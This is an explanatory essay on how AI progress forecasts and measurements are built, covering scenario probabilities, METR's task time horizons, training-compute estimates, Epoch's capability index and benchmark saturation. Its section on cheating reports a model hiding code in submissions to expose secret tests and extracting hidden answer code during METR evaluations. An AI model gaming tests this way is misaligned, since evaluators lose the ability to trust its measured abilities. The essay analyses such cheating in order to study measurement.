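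The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) replied in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* on the day the comment appeared. He linked it to an earlier article in which Hausfather had argued that business as usual would probably bring only about 3°C of warming, rather than the usually cited 3 to 5°C. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, welcomed the end of the phrase "business as usual" but did not think that dropping it would achieve much by itself. Later that year, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy argued in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that the world's emissions had followed the pathway. Hausfather and Peters responded that two lower scenarios fitted near-term cumulative emissions much better.

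This last exchange could not settle which future was likely. The pathways differ little in their early years, and cumulative emissions are mostly past emissions, so a shift from one pathway to another shows up slowly in the total. A scenario's good fit so far is weak evidence for its later years, just as a straight line and an S-curve can both fit the same AI time-horizon data.

### Whether to attach probabilities

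People could mistake RCP8.5 for the most likely future partly because its developers had not assigned it a probability. Climate scientists had already argued about whether scenarios should be published without probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 emissions scenarios generated with six computer models and declined to say how likely each one was.

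The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the reasoning on his side, which is that decision-makers who receive no probabilities will inevitably supply their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases in judgement.

Two of the scenarios' developers, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and nobody can rerun a century of economic and political history. The IPCC, summarizing this side, adds that the models, their parameters and the interactions between them are unknown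 or contested. Probabilities drawn from experts may therefore misrepresent how little anyone knows.

Demographers had the same argument earlier. In a 1971 paper, Keyfitz asked official statisticians to publish a probability distribution for future population, and Hoem answered that this would suggest more knowledge than they had. He could point to Finland, where the statistician Leo Törnqvist published high and low series in 1949 that he intended as an 80% interval. Total population and births were both above the upper limit in every year from 1950 until Törnqvist reviewed the results in 1965. This supports Hoem, because a careful forecaster was far too confident, but it also supports Keyfitz, because the stated probability let people see that the interval was too narrow. When high and low variants have no stated probability, no one can say they were badly chosen, even if they miss for fifteen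 years.

Part of the dispute comes from asking for the probability of a detailed scenario, which is always low. If a scenario combines five independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance, the whole has a 17% chance, and every added detail lowers that further. Probabilities are more useful for ranges of outcomes, such as warming of more than 3°C, or for single assumptions. A government deciding whether to tax carbon gains little from an estimate that it has a 40% chance of doing so, but it does need odds on matters outside its control, including what other governments will do. Schneider's argument is therefore stronger for matters outside the reader's control, and Grubler and Nakicenovic's is stronger for the reader's own decisions.

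The OECD and the UK government, among others, have published AI scenarios without likelihoods. Such scenarios can show which policies would work in several different futures. But a reader who sees four scenarios, with progress stalling in one, may well conclude that a stall has a one-in-four chance, although the writers simply chose how many scenarios to include. Another reader may pick whichever outcome looks reasonable without examining the assumptions. Keyfitz thought that anyone who chose a population projection that way might as well pick a random number.

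Readers can also expect more from AI scenarios than from climate scenarios, because errors in their probabilities would show sooner. Keyfitz observed that demographers learn whether they were right after 20 or 30 years, too late to improve much, whereas unemployment forecasters find out within months. AI scenarios for 2030 are closer to unemployment forecasts. However, some of their most important assumptions, such as how far AI will speed up AI research, have no close precedent. A wide range with reasons, say 10% to 40% for a stall before 2030, would reflect that uncertainty and still tell readers more than giving no probability. Publishers who think even this would mislead can at least say which assumptions separate their scenarios and which of those are choices.

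### Conditions that drop out of AI forecasts

Giving a probability does not protect a forecast from losing its condition. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) among its experts. The definition was demanding: better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. The date also holds only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median answer gave an 80% chance. The probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly

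0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

This calculation is approximate, because the two medians summarise separate answers and may come from different people. Still, anyone who writes that "experts expect AGI by 2050" presents a chance of about 40% as an even chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens after 2050.

The AI Futures medians for an Automated Coder hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition takes only half a sentence to state, so anyone shortening the forecast for a headline is likely to cut it.

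Suppose a reader accepts Halstead's median of January 2029 for the Automated Coder but sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to delay it well past that date. The reader's probability that it arrives by January 2029 is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, and the reader's median moves to the date by which Halstead's conditional probability reaches about 71%. The same adjustment could add many years to the median of Lifland's forecast, which reaches 90% only in 2070.

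The date a reader should use depends on the decision. A minister considering whether to slow AI development needs the conditional date, which assumes no slowdown and so provides a reference point for judging the policy, as CBO's baseline does for a tax bill. A university deciding what to teach programmers who will graduate in 2030 cannot control the pace of AI, so it needs a forecast that accounts for the chance that others will slow it.

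## How a task time horizon is constructed

Ana and Ben both began their calculations from 320 minutes, the 50% time horizon that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. That figure depends on METR's choice of tasks, human completion times and fitted curve, and other reasonable choices can change a recent model's horizon by a third or more.

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than completing single steps, which is why METR chose to measure task length. METR also found that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

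### Tasks, human times and runs

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. Another 66 are mostly very short tasks that METR wrote to test early models, and 5 are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. The tasks take humans from one second to more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can score, which excludes much office work.

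For most tasks, METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing the work. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task's length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while an ordinary average would give 5. If nobody finished the task, or METR did not hire anyone to try it, a researcher estimates the length.

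METR then places the model inside agent software that lets it use tools and see the results. It launches six separate runs for each task (earlier evaluations typically had eight), and reviewers check the runs that look like cheating before METR settles the scores. Finally, it fits this curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5. METR's software finds the h and β for each model that make that model's recorded results most probable. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar problems, and METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 has a total weight of 4.

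### A small example

Suppose a model attempts a 30-minute task ten times and passes eight times, then attempts an eight-hour task ten times and passes twice. Rearranging the formula, with natural logarithms, gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

The odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short task and 1 to 4 on the long one, and ln 4 is 1.39, so

1.39 = β(ln h − ln 30)

−1.39 = β(ln h − ln 480)

Adding the equations gives ln h = (ln 30 + ln 480) / 2, so h = √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes. Putting that into the first equation gives β = 1. The model has a two-hour horizon although it never attempted a two-hour task.

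If the model had passed the eight-hour task three times instead of twice, the same steps would give a horizon of 168 minutes, which is 40% longer. A real evaluation has far more data, but only a few of its tasks lie near a strong model's horizon, and those tasks provide most of the information about it. METR measures this sensitivity by redrawing families, tasks and attempts at random, with repeats, and refitting the curve each time. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

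### Which tasks, and how long they are

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, and only 14 of them took people between one and four hours. The best models' horizons rose through that range during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks, but METR put its horizon at just under an hour. The model had failed every two- to four-hour task, of which there were only about six.

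In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These changes altered the estimated time horizons of the same models. Opus 4.5's estimate rose from 289 to 320 minutes, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. Because estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, the trend since 2023 became steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considered the new suite an improvement.

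Only 5 of the 31 long tasks have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how such an estimate can arise. Nobody hired by METR had finished the contributor's task, so METR's main evidence was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if that number was higher. The contributor vouched for the number's honesty but distrusted the incentive, and noted that METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

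In March 2026, METR estimated that the time taken in a single human attempt falls within a factor of three of a task's true length about 80% of the time, and that researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four about 80% of the time. Errors this large tend to inflate the time horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks labeled longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. For example, a model that completes a task labeled 20 hours may have done work that takes a person only ten.

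However, the measured human times may be too short, because people could drop a task that was going badly, METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, and it averaged only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had left those attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

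Together, these errors could make progress look too fast, because underestimating the lengths of short tasks and overestimating those of long tasks exaggerates the growth in models' horizons. In METR notes, one of the method's main authors replies that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so errors of this kind would hardly change the long-run slope. That range is about 13 doublings, so one false doubling would matter little, but it would matter more over a shorter record. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5's of 320 minutes are six and a half doublings apart, so one false doubling would be 15% of the total. The author accepts this concern, raised by METR's Tom Cunningham, as a possible source of error in estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

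When the HCAST contributor left out the estimated task times, the projected date for month-long tasks barely moved. But the best models then had horizons of under an hour and almost never passed the long tasks, so the lengths assigned to those tasks had little effect on the result. Horizons have since reached lengths where most tasks lack measured times, which the contributor had warned could become a problem.

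Another of the contributor's tests kept only the HCAST tasks that METR had never published, in case models had seen the others in training. At first this moved the date to mid-2039. METR's researchers suspected that the filter had removed the easiest tasks, leaving the early models with no measurable horizon. When the contributor restored METR's short tasks, the date returned to about mid-2030. METR wanted more private tasks and more human completion times, but one of its researchers said it had already spent over $150,000 on timing people and had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable margins.

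### Which curve

METR also found that, until 3 March 2026, its curve-fitting software had mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Suppose the results show that a strong model passes 60% of eight-hour tasks. A curve through that point with β = 1 reaches 50% at 12 hours and 80% at 3 hours. With β = 0.6, it reaches 50% at 15.7 hours and 80% at about 1.6 hours. A flatter curve therefore makes a strong model look better at 50% and worse at 80%. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Reducing Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon by 20% would delay Ana's dates by about 29 days and Ben's by 67.

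Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way. METR tested this by treating Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on its chart in March, as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. METR therefore tried several other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. The table gives METR's estimates of how much each choice matters for recent models.

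| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | Down by up to 20% | Generally up |
| Using another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has published | Usually within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Generally down |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps down 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible | Perhaps up 20%, with anything from 0% to 50% possible |
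| Drawing a different set of tasks | Often a factor of two either way | Not given |

The 40% fall in Opus 4.6's time horizon, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, came almost entirely from a few RE-Bench problems on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. All five RE-Bench tasks are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR attributed the fall mainly to how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

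METR concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Most of the alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons but kept them within the published intervals. ErnestScribbler's results are consistent with this. If the human times were wrong by as much as people usually differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could change the slope of the trend.

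In their reply to the HCAST contributor, METR's researchers had already ranked their claims by confidence. They were most confident that horizons on their tasks grow roughly exponentially, less confident in the exact doubling time, and even less confident in any single horizon. They were least confident that the results carry over to real software work.

### When the model cheats

All these calculations assume that someone can tell a pass from a failure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its usual agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected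 answer.

METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (almost six years of full-time work) because no data remained for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

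Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Marking the run as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the run assumes the remaining tasks are a fair guide to the missing ones, which is doubtful if models cheat more on harder work. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or more than thirteen months of progress at Ana's pace.

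METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one doubtful result, but the judgement is not new evidence that the trend continued. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential information and changed none of its conclusions.

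### Success half the time or four times in five

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Real models' curves are often flatter. METR's figures for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, imply a β of about 0.6. If Opus 4.5's curve had the same slope, its 50% horizon of 320 minutes would correspond to an 80% horizon of only about 32 minutes. Someone could truthfully describe such a model as handling five-hour tasks or half-hour tasks, depending on the success rate they had in mind.

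A 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model passed about a third of the tasks on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks the model would always pass could delegate them safely, even though the average success rate would look too low.

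Critics dispute the 80% figure because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, to fit both easy and hard tasks. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the fit may become flatter and its 80% horizon may fall, even though it does no worse on anything. The METR author accepts this point in the notes, recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks, and explains that the 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought and that METR wanted a method people could easily understand. Fithian used a more flexible curve of this kind, which predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did.

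In METR's tests, a simpler curve with the same β for every model better predicted results on held-out tasks. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two must double at the same rate. METR argues that horizons at higher success rates probably follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are alike. This argument is weaker than it looks because both trends come from the same curves. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

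### Whether the horizon describes real work

Many people who see the chart know none of this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople reposting it with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR has listed several reasons why the chart does not show that, one of which is that horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. For making coffee in the real world, the notes give Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, a horizon of only about two minutes.

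The test tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. Any task that a computer can score can also be used for training, so developers may improve their models on the sort of work that METR measures. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours it takes an engineer, did not predict whether a model would succeed. The METR notes do not explain why.

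Very long horizons are even harder to interpret, because most projects that take people months involve colleagues and managers, and METR's suite has no tasks that involve a conversation with a person. According to the notes, there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could replace an employee who gets regular feedback or that it could do the whole job alone.

Internal company data allow a rough comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months,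 slower than Ana's pace and faster than Ben's. The October level is far below the 16 hours or more that METR had reported for Claude Mythos Preview in May, though part of the gap may arise because METR bases task lengths on how long newcomers to a project take.

At 80% success, the same calculation gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so real-world ability hardly grew by this standard, though it grew quickly by the other. This fits Naam's claim, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the gap between the charts and real work is widening. The 80% values are less certain because they lie far below the two-hour tasks in the data and depend entirely on the shape of the curve. Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to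 run finished models.

METR has been trying to measure longer and more varied tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as already nearly saturated. In November, even with longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Besides the failed attempts to design new evaluations, Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kinds of task and was not surprised by the results. METR's staff had to judge the evaluations themselves, so tests of this sort take more human labour and a pass depends on the judge's opinion.

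## Choices inside compute and benchmark series

Training compute and benchmark series both depend on choices that people seldom mention when they quote the growth rate, though they look more like plain records than METR's time horizons do. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmark makers keep correcting and replacing their tests.

### Estimating an undisclosed training run

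Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. The first multiplies the number of chips by the training time, by each chip's peak speed, and by utilisation, the share of that peak that a real run achieves. OpenAI reported that it trained the large version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip. Epoch assumed a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 30%, which gives

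2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, so the true figure could easily be two-thirds higher.

The second method counts operations. For a typical language model, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from the result takes another four.

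DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough about its V3 model to estimate the training compute in two ways, and both estimates appear in the data notes to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Counting operations, with 37 billion parameters active per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported about 2.7 million chip-hours, which would give 4.4 to 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the usual utilisation. The two methods agree only if DeepSeek's utilisation was about 22%, so assuming the usual rate would have overstated the run's compute by a third or more.

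When developers disclose almost nothing, Epoch can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. Epoch used this method to estimate GPT-4 Turbo's compute at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The method assumes that the developers are about equally efficient, so it overestimates the compute of a developer with better algorithms. Epoch restricts the comparison to models of similar efficiency where it can, and warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, since that would be circular.

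Epoch AI labels each record "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value lies within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way with 90% probability. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record because it relied on second-hand reports. But it estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25, which is far narrower than a factor of 31 either way. Each record has one label for compute, model size and data size, based on the least certain of them, so the label can overstate the uncertainty about compute.

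Errors that vary randomly from model to model mostly cancel out in a trend, but errors that grow over time distort it. Compute estimates may have this problem because developers have become more secretive. Suppose estimated compute rose fivefold a year for five years, or 3,125-fold, but the earliest estimates were accurate and the latest were all three times too high. The true rise would be about 1,042-fold, or fourfold a year.

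### Which models count

The table shows growth rates that Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* calculated in 2024 from a single database. The last column shows what each rate would produce if it continued for five years.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | 1,160× |
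| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× | 4,180× |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo models | From 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | 1,310× |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo models | From 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× | 390× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× | 77,400× |
| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× | 3,130× |

Compute is usually said to have grown about 4x a year for notable models and about 5x for the largest, which is right for 2010 to 2024. Notable models include those that set a record on a well-known benchmark, attracted more than 1,000 citations or had many users. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from the early years, and after 2018 compute for the largest models also grew about 4x a year. Language models grew fastest because they started small, and their growth slowed to about 5x a year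 around 2020, once they caught up with the largest models of other kinds.

Epoch left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems, because they spent most of their training compute generating games to learn from. Including them lowers the later growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x. The exclusion was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its own attempts, much more. In estimating the compute for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, Epoch assumed that reinforcement learning added between 10% and 100% to the compute of the earlier training stage. Applying the AlphaGo reasoning consistently would mean deciding how much of Grok 4's compute to count.

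The number of models in the "largest" group matters much less. Epoch AI tried every group size from 1 to 20 and found similar growth rates, and it later got similar results with the top 5, 10 and 15. However, Epoch had used a different rule for frontier models in an earlier paper, and it acknowledged that the new rule gave a noticeably faster trend.

Epoch also checked whether its growth rates could have predicted later models. GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and growth of 4x to 5x a year from there gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release date, which matches the estimate of 2 × 10^25. However, GPT-4 was among the models used to calculate the growth rate, which made the test easier to pass. With only the data available in mid-2020, the annual growth rate was 3.2x for notable models and 6.9x for the largest. Those rates give about 0.8 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes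 the GPT-4 estimate but spans almost a factor of nine.

### Large models, capable models and missing models

Epoch estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with an interval of 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. If compute had grown 5x a year from GPT-4, it would have reached about 10^27 FLOP by August 2025, roughly fifteen times the estimate for GPT-5.

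This hardly affects the trend for the largest models, because Epoch ranks them by compute. GPT-5 counts only if it is among the largest at its release, and even then it falls below Grok 4, which Epoch puts at about 5 × 10^26. The compute series can therefore keep rising while the best models fall below it. On the ECI, Epoch's capability index, GPT-5 scores 150 and Grok 4 scores 147, although Grok 4 used about eight times as much compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models, and that some people blame weaker algorithms. Inferring growing ability from growing compute assumes that developers use compute about equally well, and this pair is a counterexample.

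The charts in Epoch AI's *AI models* omit models that have no compute estimate. These include several leading closed models of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Epoch AI notes only that the compute was "very likely" above 10^25 FLOP. In July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, by then a year old, although growth of 5x a year would have taken the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either nobody had trained a larger model and growth had stopped for a year, or somebody had and outsiders could not tell, in which case growth could have continued at the old pace or faster.

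In November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still reported growth of 5x a year since 2020 for the five largest language models. That figure fairly summarizes the whole period but is weak evidence about the most recent year.

### How a capability index combines tests

The ECI uses item response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who sat different papers. If some students sit both papers, their results show which paper was harder, and that makes everyone's marks comparable. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index treats benchmarks as papers and models as students, and expects each score to follow

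score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. It is the same kind of curve as METR's, with the benchmark's difficulty in place of task length. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch's software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together, and reports a 90% interval for each model.

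*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that capabilities rose roughly in a straight line over time. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, and nothing in the method favours a straight line, so this result is better evidence of steady progress than any single benchmark could provide.

The size of a point on Epoch's index is a convention. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those models appeared 413 days apart. Every edition with these anchors must therefore show a gain of 20 points between them, or almost 18 points a year, whichever benchmarks it uses. Epoch AI points out that only comparisons between rates are meaningful. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even equal steps are a product of the statistical model, just as a rise in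 IQ from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. Fithian describes this as a trade, since the index gives up a unit that people can interpret in order to combine many benchmarks.

The index also assumes one general ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a rebuild by outside researchers, uses four kinds of skill instead. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved the dates when AI would overtake groups of human experts by a few months to years.

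A model's past score can change even when nobody has retested it, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together. Epoch's *Overview* counted 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and its *Included benchmarks* now counts 59, with 264 models. Epoch also changed its statistical method on 4 November, according to the staff page *Alexander Barry*. The resulting shifts are usually small. When Epoch admitted older models with fewer scores, the largest change in rank was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd. Epoch's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, while its page on the model gave 167. One point is about 26 days of progress at the current pace, which matters little for a trend but could change which model appears to lead.

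### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI claims that progress almost doubled in speed in April 2024. It started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that set a new record, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose the one with the smallest error, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

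The two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of the resampled datasets, even after a penalty for the extra complexity, which is good evidence that progress sped up. The date and size of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

The slower early rate is estimated from only a few, poorly measured models. The record score rose by less than nine points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, while the 90% interval for the original GPT-4 is 18 points wide.

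Epoch AI did not compare its two lines with a curve that speeds up smoothly, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that real accelerations might be more continuous. This matters for extrapolation because progress continues at the new rate after a single jump, but keeps speeding up on a smooth curve. More recent data favour the jump, because *Trends in AI* reports a straight-line rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. That page dates the change from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and compares them with non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. It therefore compares two kinds of model rather than two periods, and its starting date falls just outside the interval for the break.

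Epoch calculates that METR's series also sped up by about 40% in October 2024. However, METR's time horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks in the index, so the index and METR's series are not independent. A 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics.

The projection depends heavily on the choice of rate. If each doubling of METR's horizon corresponds to about five points, the five doublings from Opus 4.5's horizon to a month of work would take nineteen months at the rate after the break and three years at the rate before it.

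### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Near a benchmark's maximum score, scores flatten even if ability keeps rising. Suppose a model starts at 131.4 on the index and improves by 14 points every year. Its expected score on ARC-AGI would start at 5%, then rise to 50%, 95% and 99.7% in successive years. The last gain is only 4.7 percentage points, although ability grew as much as in the earlier years. Somebody who saw only the scores might conclude that progress had stalled.

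Benchmarks tend to reach this stage within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Test makers can delay it by including questions of very different difficulty, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that this leaves few questions at each level and makes the results noisier. Any long record of benchmark scores therefore has to move from one test to another, and the tests themselves change.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), but on a corrected set of 43 problems that Epoch had published in June. Epoch had found errors in about 40% of the original problems. If those problems were impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the old set was 60%, and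 the early 5% was about 8% of the solvable problems. The correction barely affects this comparison, because a rise to 98% is as impressive from 8% as from 5%. It matters far more in the middle of the range, where an old score of 45% becomes 75%.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model was the same for both scores, but the harness, the software that connects a model to the test, was different. The harness used for the higher score had features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

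The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The best score it had verified in July was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 5, so the like-for-like score roughly doubled in six weeks. Plotting 99.9% instead would show it more than tripling. The higher figure is still useful to a customer who wants to know what the model can do with the best available tools. For the ECI, Epoch similarly takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort.

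SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in software. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If those tests rejected every honest solution, no model could score above 84% without having seen the answers. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so reported scores could be too low or too high overall. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September but still includes it in the index as one of 59 benchmarks.

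### What a series needs before people can call it agreed

Two people who both accept that compute grows "about 5x a year" may have different models in mind, and an ECI value may have changed since one of them looked it up. To agree on a series, they need to know its selection rule, version, estimation method, error and date. The table gives these for three of the claims above.

| Fact | Compute grows 5x a year | Progress sped up in April 2024 | GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 |
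|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Five largest language models, where an estimate exists | Record-setting models, 17 of 149 | One model |
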